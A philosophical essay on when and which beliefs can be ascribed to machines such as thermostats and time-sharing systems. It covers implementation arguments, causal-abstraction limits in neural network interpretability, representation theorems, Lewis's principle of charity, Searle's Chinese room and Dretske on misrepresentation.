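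We can try to match this program to a machine that merely keeps two identical logs of all requests in two separate regions. We group the first region's logs by how many runs Ann would have left, and the second region's logs by how many Ben would have left. The machine matches the program as long as the logs are identical. But the regions must also behave correctly in combinations that never arise in ordinary use. Suppose the first log contains two requests from Ann, so that she has no runs left, and the second is empty, so that Ben has two. If Ann asks again, the second log then contains one request from Ann. We grouped that log under Ben having two runs left, because Ann's first request uses up her own run, but under the program he should now have one. So the machine doesn't implement the program, because what happens in Ben's region doesn't depend on what is in Ann's.

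A system without the program's real structure could pass the test only if every region copied the records of all the others at every step. With three regions, each record would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length after 100 steps. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could pass in this way, though he thought even an impossibly large one should not count as running the program. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but left the details open.

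He also worried that requiring separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data to wherever there is space, so one component may be in different places at different times. But he showed that if we drop the requirement altogether and define the components by arbitrary groupings of total states, the new automata are as easy to implement as the old ones.

This makes Searle's claim that the wall runs WordStar very unlikely, because the wall's parts would need to affect one another in the way WordStar's do. Chalmers accepted that most objects implement several simple automata and that we choose which of them to mention, but that choice does not make the wall run WordStar.

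### Changing only the outer layer

In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that any sufficiently complex system can be made to match an intelligent agent by changing only its input and output layer. A bucket of water can serve as an example. If each series of disturbances leaves the water in a different state, that state records the past disturbances, and we can group such states to match the agent's. To give the bucket the agent's behaviour as well, we add one device that turns light and sound into disturbances, and another that reads the water's state and produces the agent's speech or movement.

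The bucket without these devices would then differ from the agent only in its inputs and outputs. This is awkward for functionalists, who expected most of what makes something a mind to be inside it. They can't simply reply that the bucket lacks the right inputs and outputs, because a paralysed person whose senses have failed also lacks normal ones. Chalmers answered that such a person's brain would still respond in the right way if something stimulated it beyond the failed senses.

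The bucket example is weak partly because its output device must distinguish an enormous number of states of the water and produce the right response to each. Calling the device an outer layer hides how much of the agent's organisation it contains. The example also groups total states of the water without applying Chalmers's requirement of separate regions.

Functionalists can also restrict which states may be grouped together as one belief. They might require the states to be physically similar in some respect, or to produce their effects by the same mechanism. Godfrey-Smith thought functionalists could resist arguments like his, but only by revising the popular view that functional descriptions are independent of physical ones. A strict requirement of physical similarity would also threaten multiple realizability. Functionalists can reduce this threat by requiring similarity only among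 the states of one machine, so that a human and a Martian could still share a belief.

### Does the economy criterion exclude the rock?

Under McCarthy's exact economy rule, a stone that does not change or behave has no beliefs, because a belief predicate would have nothing to account for. Putnam's rock changes all the time, so we need to check whether the rule still excludes beliefs in its case.

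Let B ascribe "it is Ann's turn" in state a and "it is Ben's turn" in state b, and let the alternative be the empty predicate. Suppose that to account for a state change, a predicate need only ascribe a suitable change of belief alongside it. Then B accounts for six changes between 12:00 and 12:07, and the empty predicate for none. The rule no longer favours the empty predicate, so the rock may still count as having beliefs.

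The rule does better if "accounts for" means that the beliefs *explain* the changes. We chose the states in a and b after writing down the rock's history, so we can't use the belief that it is Ann's turn to predict what will happen to the rock next. On this reading, B accounts for no more than the empty predicate does, so the rule excludes the rock's beliefs.

A rock with a clock and a dial is harder to exclude, because we can reliably predict that a state in group b will follow a state in group a. But we defined the groups to make this prediction true. We could require B to explain something we can describe without using B, such as a refusal to run Ann's job. The rock does nothing of that kind. McCarthy did not state this requirement, but it fits his practical reasons for ascribing beliefs.

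McCarthy's more general preference for few and stable beliefs doesn't rule out B, which ascribes only two different beliefs to the rock, fewer than he ascribed to a thermostat. B's complexity is in the description of the states that go with each belief. Putnam's method needs a new entry for every minute, so a week's run needs 10,080 entries, while the quota program's table has six however long it runs. An economy criterion that also counted the length of this description would exclude Putnam's original rock. McCarthy's preference for predicates that apply to a whole family of machines has a similar effect, because another rock would need an entirely new list.

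Even under this stronger criterion, an ordinary clock implements the alternation between A and B, since "odd minutes" and "even minutes" are short descriptions. This is acceptable, because a clock does alternate. We need the other criteria to deny that it has beliefs about Ann. The clock's states do not come from observations or communications about Ann, and it does nothing that a belief about her would explain.

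Economy does not rule out ascribing beliefs to the bucket with its two devices, because that system acts like an intelligent agent and ascribing beliefs to it helps us predict what it will do. McCarthy could accept that the whole system has beliefs, as long as he denied that the water has them on its own.

### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they try to find out what algorithm a neural network uses. A network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Chalmers's separate regions are of limited use here, because several neurons may together encode one thing, and each may also help to encode others.

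Many researchers therefore use *causal abstraction*, which compares interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. For example, a language model given "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm records in a variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether the model does this, researchers take the part of its activations that supposedly encodes the variable and replace it with the same part from a sentence in which the giver was named first. The algorithm then predicts "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

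To find the part that encodes the variable, researchers first redescribe the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map. They usually allow only linear maps, which in practice rotate or reflect the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

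1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we could all finite texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, with a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables in a suitable order and at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

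The proof resembles Chalmers's construction with an input memory. By the second assumption, the activations in each layer are a complete record of the input. There are more real numbers than inputs, so a single number can encode the whole record. The alignment map uses one such number to represent each of the algorithm's variables. When researchers replace one of these numbers, they usually create a combination that the network never produces by itself. The map has to turn this combination back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the output that the algorithm requires. We can define the map to select those, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

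The theorem covers only interventions that use values the network or the algorithm can produce, which are the kind researchers normally test. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers round them. Finally, it shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. They used four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task with the two names. But non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random. These models do not meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from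 the start. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

They also trained small networks to use a known algorithm, which gives the kind of test McCarthy wanted, where we know the right answer in advance. Two algorithms compute the same result in different ways:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

Linear maps gave about 100% for whichever of the two algorithms the network used. For the other algorithm, they gave about 75% when the network used the first and 65% when it used the second. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for both algorithms in both cases, so one could not tell from those scores which algorithm the network had learned.

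Some non-linear maps failed. In another task, a network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. One proposed algorithm copied the first vector before computing the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it reached no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. The researchers thought their maps lacked the capacity to fit the complicated function that the proof describes.

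Testing a map on new cases may be the most useful restriction. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. This suggests that the earlier success on untrained models depended on particular names. But testing on new cases doesn't fully solve the problem, because the non-linear maps that failed to distinguish the two logical algorithms had also passed a test on new inputs.

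*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects linearity to the question of which interventions may count as evidence that a network implements an algorithm. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes. If that is right, a restriction to linear maps loses little for present language models. But Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a code that arranges the days of the week in a circle may count as linear if one feature can have several dimensions. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about linear maps from brains to models, which some think too permissive and others too restrictive.

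Restricting the map is a way to keep the description of the states simple, rather than to limit the number of beliefs. Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier researchers tried to measure the complexity of the tools they used to read information from networks, but did not agree on how much complexity to allow. They found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. McCarthy's definition has the same gap, since he gives no rule for how complicated a grouping of states may be before the beliefs it ascribes stop explaining anything.

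## When several belief ascriptions fit the same machine

Even if we agree that a machine has beliefs, the criteria in β may not settle which beliefs it has. McCarthy thought it would be embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs satisfied β for a program built to reason with stored sentences.

A second set of beliefs that fits the same machine is easy to construct. Suppose a program stores "Ann is over quota", "Ann is at terminal 3" and "Nobody over quota may run a job", and therefore refuses a job from terminal 3. A rival predicate swaps Ann and Ben, ascribing to the program the beliefs that Ben is over quota and that Ben is at terminal 3. These beliefs are as consistent and economical as the stored ones, and they explain the refusal equally well because they imply that Ben may not run a job. If the program prints "Ann is over quota", we can say that it uses "Ann" as a name for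 Ben. The rival beliefs are false, since Ann is the one at terminal 3, but β allows a good predicate to ascribe false beliefs.

### Counting the thermostat's possible beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat is simple enough for us to count the alternatives. It has three states, which we can call cold, middle and hot, after the temperature at the sensor. With the three sentences "The room is too cold", "The room is OK" and "The room is too hot", there are nine state-sentence pairs and so 2⁹ = 512 belief predicates, as for the quota program. No two of the sentences can be true together. If we rule out predicates on which the thermostat believes two incompatible sentences in the same state, it believes one of the three or none in each state, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 predicates.

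McCarthy also wanted changes of internal state to count as changes of belief where reasonable. If the beliefs must differ from state to state, 24 predicates remain, and only six of these ascribe a belief in every state.

One of the 24 predicates is a problem for McCarthy's own choice. It ascribes "The room is too cold" in the cold state, "The room is too hot" in the hot state, and nothing in the middle state. McCarthy's predicate ascribes the same two beliefs and adds "The room is OK". But the smaller predicate seems to explain just as much, because a thermostat with no belief about the room has no reason to send a signal. If so, two beliefs are better than three under McCarthy's exact economy rule. He could reply that believing "The room is OK" gives the thermostat a reason to do nothing, but then we need to know whether doing nothing requires a reason.

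Two other rivals differ more from the standard predicate:

| | Standard | Reversed | About the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold state | "The room is too cold" | "The room is too hot" | "The sensor is too cold" |
| Middle state | "The room is OK" | "The room is OK" | "The sensor is OK" |
| Hot state | "The room is too hot" | "The room is too cold" | "The sensor is too hot" |
| Goal | The room should be OK | The room should be as far from OK as possible | The sensor should be OK |

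Under the reversed predicate, the thermostat turns the heat on in the cold state because it believes the room is too hot and wants it hotter. In the hot state, it believes the room is too cold and turns the heat off. In the middle state it sends no signal, but the furnace keeps its last setting, so the temperature keeps moving until it is no longer OK. The thermostat's actions would therefore achieve its goal if its beliefs were true.

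The reversed predicate ascribes as many beliefs as the standard one, and those beliefs change at the same times. Neither predicate contains the other, so the exact economy rule does not apply. If the thermostat only gives commands, the criterion about assertions does not apply either.

The best argument against the reversed predicate uses the criterion of reasonable change. This criterion allows new beliefs to come in as observations, which McCarthy described as beliefs about the environment "the information for which comes in on the input lines". But the reversed beliefs depend on the temperature reading as reliably as the standard ones do. To exclude them, we have to add that a reading of 18 °C is a reason to believe that the room is cold, not hot. McCarthy did not state this kind of principle about what a machine *ought* to believe on its evidence. He did require a good predicate to agree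 with our ideas of what the machine would believe, and the reversed predicate plainly doesn't, but the criteria were supposed to spell those ideas out.

The thermostat's constant failure doesn't count against the reversed predicate. Under that predicate, the thermostat heats a room that it believes is too hot, and soon comes to believe that the room is OK. A person would notice that something had gone wrong, but the thermostat has no beliefs about what heating does, so the new belief doesn't conflict with anything it believed before.

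The predicate about the sensor is not among the 512, because it uses different sentences. Six sentences give 18 pairs and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 predicates. Suppose someone puts a lamp under the thermostat on a cold day. Under the standard predicate, the thermostat now falsely believes that the room is too hot, while under the sensor predicate it correctly believes that the sensor is too hot. Either belief explains why it turns the heat off.

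McCarthy's description of observations could exclude the beliefs about the sensor, because they are not about the environment if the sensor is part of the machine. But we could also draw the machine's boundary so that it includes the switch but not the sensor. His preference for predicates that cover a family of machines excludes "The metal strip is too straight", since many thermostats have no strip, but not "The sensor is too cold", which applies to them all. The standard predicate is more useful to a repairer, who can say that the lamp has fooled the thermostat, but usefulness in repairs is not one of the seven criteria.

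If both the standard and the reversed predicates are reasonably good, McCarthy's rule about agreement leaves the thermostat with one belief, "The room is OK", in the middle state only, and with no goal, because the two goals are opposed. Both predicates would also agree on "The room is not OK" in the other two states if we added it to each as an obvious consequence. But that belief does not explain why the thermostat turns the heat on in one state and off in the other. If the predicate about the sensor also counts as good, all three agree only on vaguer sentences such as "Something is not OK".

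### Changing beliefs and goals together

The reversed predicate works because we changed the goal to match the beliefs. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls this the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire, which arises for any attempt to measure a person's beliefs from their choices alone.

We can make such changes systematically if beliefs come in degrees. In decision theory, an agent gives each possible situation s a probability P(s), and each action a has a utility U(a,s), which measures how good its result would be in that situation. The agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility, the sum of P(s) × U(a,s) over all situations. Suppose the time-sharing system has to decide whether to start Ann's job without knowing whether the tape drive works. Waiting has a utility of 0 either way. Here are two accounts of what the system believes and wants:

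| | Drive works | Drive is broken | Expected utility of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| First account: utility of starting | 10 | −20 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Second account: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Second account: utility of starting | 16 | −8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

By one account, the system is fairly confident in the drive and strongly averse to a failed job. By the other, it thinks the drive is as likely to be broken as not, and it minds a failure less. Both say that it will start the job. We can choose any new probabilities P′, provided that none of them is zero, and calculate new utilities with the formula

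U′(a,s) = U(a,s) × P(s) / P′(s).

Then P′(s) × U′(a,s) always equals P(s) × U(a,s), so every action keeps the same expected utility.

New evidence does not distinguish the accounts either. Suppose the system receives an error message that is three times as likely if the drive is broken as if it works. The probability that the drive works falls from 0.8 to 4/7 on one account and from 0.5 to 1/4 on the other. The expected utility of starting falls to about −2.9 and −2 respectively, so both accounts now imply that the system will wait.

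If the first account assigns an extra hour of computer time a utility of 1 whether or not the drive works, the second assigns it 1.6 if the drive works and 0.4 if it is broken. We can exclude the second account by assuming that the same outcome is equally good in every situation. Frank Ramsey made a similar assumption when he measured belief by choices. He looked for a proposition that mattered to a person only because of the prizes that depended on it. If she would get one of two unequal prizes if the proposition was true and the other if it was false, and she did not care which was which, he concluded that she believed it to degree one half.

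Results of this kind are called representation theorems. A typical one assumes that an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It then shows that exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, ranks the options as the agent does. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems consider only utilities that do not depend on the situation. The uniqueness therefore holds only among such utilities, and people's real utilities arguably do depend on the situation.

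They also stress that an agent can be *representable* as having certain beliefs without having them. For example, we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it uses only his preferences.

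McCarthy and Lewis could both deny that the example is possible as described, because they think that what a state leads to is part of what makes it a belief. Lewis could also allow a special form of the example, in which the new state of Holmes's brain is one that leads most other people who are in it to behave like Moriarty. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate the first reply and correctly answer that it needs an assumption that the theorem does not establish. Functionalists are willing to make that assumption.

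The theorems also have limited application to people, whose preferences often violate the conditions. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could invent utilities to fit this behaviour because, as Meacham and Weisberg observe, every option maximizes expected utility relative to some pair of probability and utility functions. McCarthy's criterion that a machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals therefore excludes few belief ascriptions unless we restrict the goals.

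Another kind of alternative changes the decision rule. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that the preferences in the theorems are consistent with degrees of belief that do not obey the laws of probability. For example, we can replace each probability p with b = 1 + 9p, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If a coin is as likely to land heads as tails, each result gets 5.5, and the two add up to 11, which is more than the 10 given to certainty. But if the agent subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying by the utility, every expected utility is nine times as large, and the agent makes the same choices.

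This agent may have different beliefs, or we may have only changed the scale, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. The example with b looks like a change of scale, since a fixed rule converts every b back into a probability. The two accounts of the tape drive are a more serious case, because they differ on whether the system thinks the drive probably works.

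### Lewis's principle of charity

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. He proposed six principles that a correct account of Karl should more or less satisfy. Four of them concern language:

- Truthfulness: Karl's attitudes should include those that people have when they share a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
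- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules should give the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes.
- The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

The other two principles apply even to something that doesn't speak. The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for his behaviour, and Lewis hoped to spell this out as maximizing expected utility. The principle of charity requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis accepted that we have to judge this by our own opinions, since it would hardly be better to use opinions we don't hold.

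A crude principle of charity would give Karl all our beliefs. Lewis preferred a version that allows for Karl's different experience. It requires that some method of reasoning, I, and some system of basic values, V, meet these conditions approximately:

| | Us | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| I applied to | our evidence gives our beliefs | Karl's evidence gives Karl's beliefs |
| V applied to | our beliefs gives our desires | Karl's beliefs gives Karl's desires |

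If Karl has seen only misleading evidence, he should have the false beliefs we would have formed in his place. The conditions are only approximate because training can also affect someone's reasoning and values. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for instance.

Charity supplies the principle that McCarthy's criteria lacked. Nobody who reasons as we do would conclude from a reading of 18 °C that a room is too hot, so the reversed predicate fails the condition on beliefs. Similarly, if Ann has just logged in at terminal 3, the program that reasons with stored sentences has no evidence that Ben is there. Charity counts less clearly against the thermostat's reversed goal. McCarthy thought that a Martian or a machine would need intellectual structures like ours to solve similar problems, but might not share the many accidental features of human motives. On that view, charity is a better guide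 to a machine's beliefs than to its desires.

Charity does not settle whether the thermostat's belief is about the room or the sensor. If we had the thermostat's evidence, we would believe that both were cold. We could ascribe both beliefs, but economy favours ascribing fewer and does not determine which one to drop. When the lamp is under the thermostat, the crude principle of charity even favours the belief about the sensor, because that belief is true.

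Sometimes we can also choose between rival ascriptions by looking inside the machine. Suppose a faulty thermostat turns the heat on when the room is hot and off when it is cold. It might believe that a hot room is cold and want the room to be OK, or it might have correct beliefs and a perverse goal. Charity counts against both ascriptions, since the first involves unreasonable beliefs and the second an unreasonable goal. A repairer who finds that the wires from the sensor are crossed will say that the thermostat has false beliefs. If the wires to the furnace are crossed instead, the repairer will say that its beliefs and goal are normal but its commands have the wrong effect. Both answers rely on comparing this thermostat with others, as Lewis later recommended for Karl.

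In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis added limits on desire that leave some room for strange tastes. Someone might want a saucer of mud for a reason, but a basic desire for one, with no further reason, would be unintelligible. He also thought there were limits on which hypotheses a person could find credible before having any evidence. He called such requirements part of constitutive rationality, meaning that more or less conforming to them is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. People can still make mistakes in reasoning, because a state can count as a belief without filling the role of belief perfectly.

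### Why coherence is not enough

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), J. Robert G. Williams argues that structural rationality alone is too weak to determine what someone believes. Structural rationality is a matter of how someone's attitudes fit together. A structurally rational person has consistent degrees of belief, revises them properly in light of evidence, and chooses what she expects to be best. Williams distinguishes this from substantive rationality, which also requires her beliefs and desires to be reasonable in themselves.

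We can see why by imagining a bubble around a woman that contains everything that reaches her senses and everything she directly moves. An interpreter might claim that she believes there is nothing outside the bubble. On this interpretation, when she posts a letter to a friend, she wants only to see it disappear into the box. When a reply arrives, she believes it appeared at the edge of the bubble, as she expected. The interpreter keeps the probability she gives to each possible history inside the bubble, and transfers the value she placed on things outside to the events inside that accompanied them. Her beliefs are just as coherent as on the ordinary interpretation, and she has just as good a reason to post the letter.

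The objection to this interpretation is that her evidence gives her no reason to believe the world ends a few feet away, and that it would be bizarre to care so much about letters disappearing into boxes. These are judgements of substantive rationality. If Williams is right, we need something like Lewis's principle of charity in addition to decision theory.

The predicate about the thermostat's sensor is a mild version of the same interpretation, because it replaces beliefs and goals about the room with ones about the place where the room affects the machine. But substantive rationality does not help much here. It would be unreasonable for the woman to ignore a lifetime of evidence about the world outside the bubble, but the thermostat has only a single reading, so a belief that goes no further than the sensor is not unreasonable.

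Davidson's argument suggests that relying on substantive rationality also creates a problem for anyone who wants to define belief in physical terms, because the definition then contains the word "ought".

### Could all the constraints together leave a tie?

Lewis accepted some kinds of indeterminacy but not others. He thought it hopeless to deny that the words in a sentence could be assigned different meanings without changing the meaning of the whole sentence. He also accepted that when no account of Karl satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as might happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two accounts could both fit all the constraints perfectly while differing in Karl's beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his whole sentences. If you proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, "you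 will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

Lewis called this a credo and did not argue for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the opposing thesis, indeterminacy, is that there can never be one correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Lewis's position is reasonable where we already know which answer is right. If β approves the swapped beliefs about Ann and Ben, we have good reason to look for a missing criterion. But most of us have no firm opinion about whether a thermostat's beliefs concern the room or the sensor, so we have no similar reason to expect a further criterion to settle the question.

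McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms gives a different reason to expect a single answer, since two solutions to a long cryptogram are almost never found. Claude Shannon explained why in 1949. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. But most strings of letters are nonsense, and each additional letter in the message makes a wrong key about nine times less likely to produce readable English. For a ten-letter message, a huge number of wrong keys still work. The expected number falls below one at 28 letters and to about three in a trillion at 40.

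This calculation depends on using the same key for the whole message. If we choose a new key for every letter, any message of the right length could be the solution, however long the cryptogram is. A belief predicate can be like this, because it is a table whose entries we can each choose separately. The thermostat's table has nine entries, while the machine has only three states and sends only two signals, so the key is longer than the message. For the analogy to hold, a predicate has to follow a rule much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A single rule for a thousand users of a time-sharing system could meet this condition.

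Readers of a cryptogram also know what sensible English looks like before they start. Our test for beliefs is weaker, because we can make many strange beliefs look sensible by adjusting the goals we ascribe. Simple swaps are harder in a richer system. If a machine also has beliefs about ice, sunshine and winter coats, exchanging "hot" and "cold" makes those beliefs absurd. But we can trade probability against utility for any number of choices, and the bubble can surround a whole lifetime of evidence. More behaviour does not eliminate these alternatives, so McCarthy's analogy supports his optimism only if we add principles like charity to his criteria.

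### What to say about a tie

When two predicates remain equally good, Lewis's early view and McCarthy's rule can lead to very different conclusions. Under Lewis's original rule, the terms of a theory with two realizers name nothing, so a tie between the room and the sensor would mean that the thermostat has no beliefs. In 1994, Lewis preferred to say, at least in some cases, that the term is ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars", which could refer to either of two moons.

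Suppose the thermostat is in its cold state, and that both predicates also include the obvious consequence "Something is too cold". The policies then give these results:

| Claim about the thermostat | Lewis's early view | Lewis's later view | McCarthy's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes that the room is too cold | not true | true in one sense only | false |
| It believes that something is too cold | not true | true in both senses | true |
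| It believes that the room is too cold, or it believes that the sensor is | not true | true in both senses | false |

The early view is too severe for people as well as thermostats. A small ambiguity in how we ascribe one belief would give the whole theory a second realizer, and the person would then have no beliefs at all. McCarthy's rule keeps whatever the good predicates share, so it loses little when they are nearly the same. It loses more when they differ, as in the last row, where each predicate ascribes one of the two specific beliefs to the thermostat but the rule ascribes neither.

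The later view preserves this information and lets us keep using either predicate, as long as we don't switch between them within an explanation. It also fits Lewis's view that the physical facts settle the mental facts as far as anything does. Two physically identical thermostats would share the same ambiguity, which Lewis did not count as a mental difference between them. In *Reduction of Mind* he added that when a simple description of someone's mind is vague, a subtler one will be definite. We might say that the thermostat responds to cold at the sensor, which in an ordinary house is a reliable sign of cold in the room.

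The reasoning program needs a stricter policy because we know which answer we want in its case. If the predicate that swaps Ann and Ben counted as good, then under McCarthy's rule the program would believe that someone is over quota but not that Ann is. That would do little to help a person find out why Ann's job won't run.

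## How much structure a state needs to count as belief

A thermostat has too little structure to determine whether its beliefs are about the room or the sensor. One response is that it has no beliefs at all. Searle took this view in 1980 and used McCarthy's thermostat example to argue against a whole approach to AI. McCarthy wrote a reply that April.

### Searle's argument and McCarthy's reply

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His main example is a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and follows English rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.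 He brought in the thermostat in a digression, where his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A science of the mind must be able to tell systems that have minds from systems that don't. Otherwise it explains nothing about minds in particular.
2. The difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
3. According to McCarthy, a thermostat has beliefs in exactly the sense that people do, and so do most other machines in the room, such as the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch.
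4. So if McCarthy is right, minds are everywhere, and strong AI cannot tell us what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

Searle also argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was simply asserting this.

The third premise is wrong about what McCarthy claimed. In the sentence Searle quotes, McCarthy says that most machines "capable of problem solving performance" seem to have beliefs, and a telephone doesn't solve problems. Searle came closer to giving a reason when he said that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. But he also thought it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs, partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are, and it is hard to say what a superstitious belief would be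 in a dog.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never held the "pantheistic" view that all machinery believes. He gave two conditions for usefully ascribing beliefs to a system. Someone's knowledge about the system must be best expressed that way, and the beliefs must satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. Thermostats, he wrote, are *sometimes* such systems. His example was telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. He considered this a proper use of concepts the child already has.

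Suppose we ascribe to a light switch the belief "Someone wants light" when it is up and "Nobody wants light" when it is down, together with the goal of giving people what they want. These beliefs are consistent, arrive as communications and lead to suitable action, so the switch meets the seven criteria about as well as the thermostat does. The condition about knowledge excludes it, because "the switch is up" expresses all we know about its state in fewer words. By contrast, "it thinks the room is too hot" covers the metal strip, the electronic sensor and the candle.

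But the condition that excludes the switch refers to a person. An engineer with a drawing of the thermostat can explain the candle trick by saying that the strip bends, so belief may not be the best way to express what she knows, though it is the best way to express what the child knows. McCarthy could say that the ascription is useful to the child but not to the engineer. That does not meet Searle's second premise, which requires a difference in the systems themselves. McCarthy later stopped trying to meet it, since the 1983 memo treats belief as something we ascribe, not as an intrinsic property.

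McCarthy also had a technical reason for keeping the thermostat as a case of belief. We include 0 and 1 among the numbers, even though we wouldn't need a number system if we only dealt with empty sets and sets of one thing, and he thought a formal theory of belief should include its simple cases too. The analogy is good, but zero belongs among the numbers because it obeys nearly all their laws, with division as the exception. A thermostat draws no conclusions, so it fails McCarthy's first criterion, and including it requires judging whether that exception is as harmless as the one for division by zero.

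In the Chinese room example, McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. The machine M in β would then be the process rather than the body that runs it, so one body could have two sets of beliefs. Searle had already objected that this kind of reply would also credit his stomach with understanding, because at some level of description a stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. McCarthy's condition about knowledge helps him answer this objection, since nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a stomach to express what they know about digestion.

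McCarthy denied that complexity determines whether a system has beliefs. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars. He thought the same was perhaps true of a computer's basic hardware without a program. He didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the same hardware can run a payroll or a chess game equally well, so its states have nothing to do with wages or pawns until someone loads a program. How a system uses its states seems to matter more than how many parts it has, and most later proposals are about use.

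### Being able to be wrong

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that beliefs must be able to be wrong. Smoke can't be wrong about fire, because it means fire only when there is one. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine doesn't mean fire. On Dretske's account, a state represents that something is the case only if its function is to indicate this and it could occur even when this is not the case. A fuel gauge meets the requirement because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is, and it can stick at "full" when the tank is empty.

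The candle seems to show that the thermostat meets it too. But the thermostat is in error only if its function is to indicate the room's temperature. If its function is to indicate its sensor's temperature, it is right even with the candle underneath. We could ask the manufacturer which function it has, but then the function comes from people's purposes, which is how Searle explained all such talk about tools.

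In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske discussed a natural case with the same difficulty. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field leads them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can lead them up into that water. Either a bacterium led up this way has misrepresented where the oxygen is, or it has correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field, and we can't determine which from its biology.

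Dretske required more structure to settle whether a thermostat's state is about the room or the sensor. Suppose a second sensor, of another kind and on the opposite wall, can also put the thermostat into its cold state. We can no longer say that this state is about the first sensor, but someone might still say that it is about one sensor *or* the other. To exclude this, Dretske required a system that can learn new signs of the same thing. If the list of signs keeps changing, no fixed list describes what the state is about, but all the signs indicate the cold room. This gives a principled reason to choose the room over the sensor. The ordinary thermostat, however, fails the stricter test.

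The time-sharing system better meets the requirement that a believer can be wrong, since it can record ten hours of use for Ann when she has used one. But it usually has only one source for this information and can't learn to use others. Being able to be wrong isn't enough for belief even in a system with more than one source, since a fuel gauge with two sensors still wouldn't have beliefs.

### Joining other beliefs in inference

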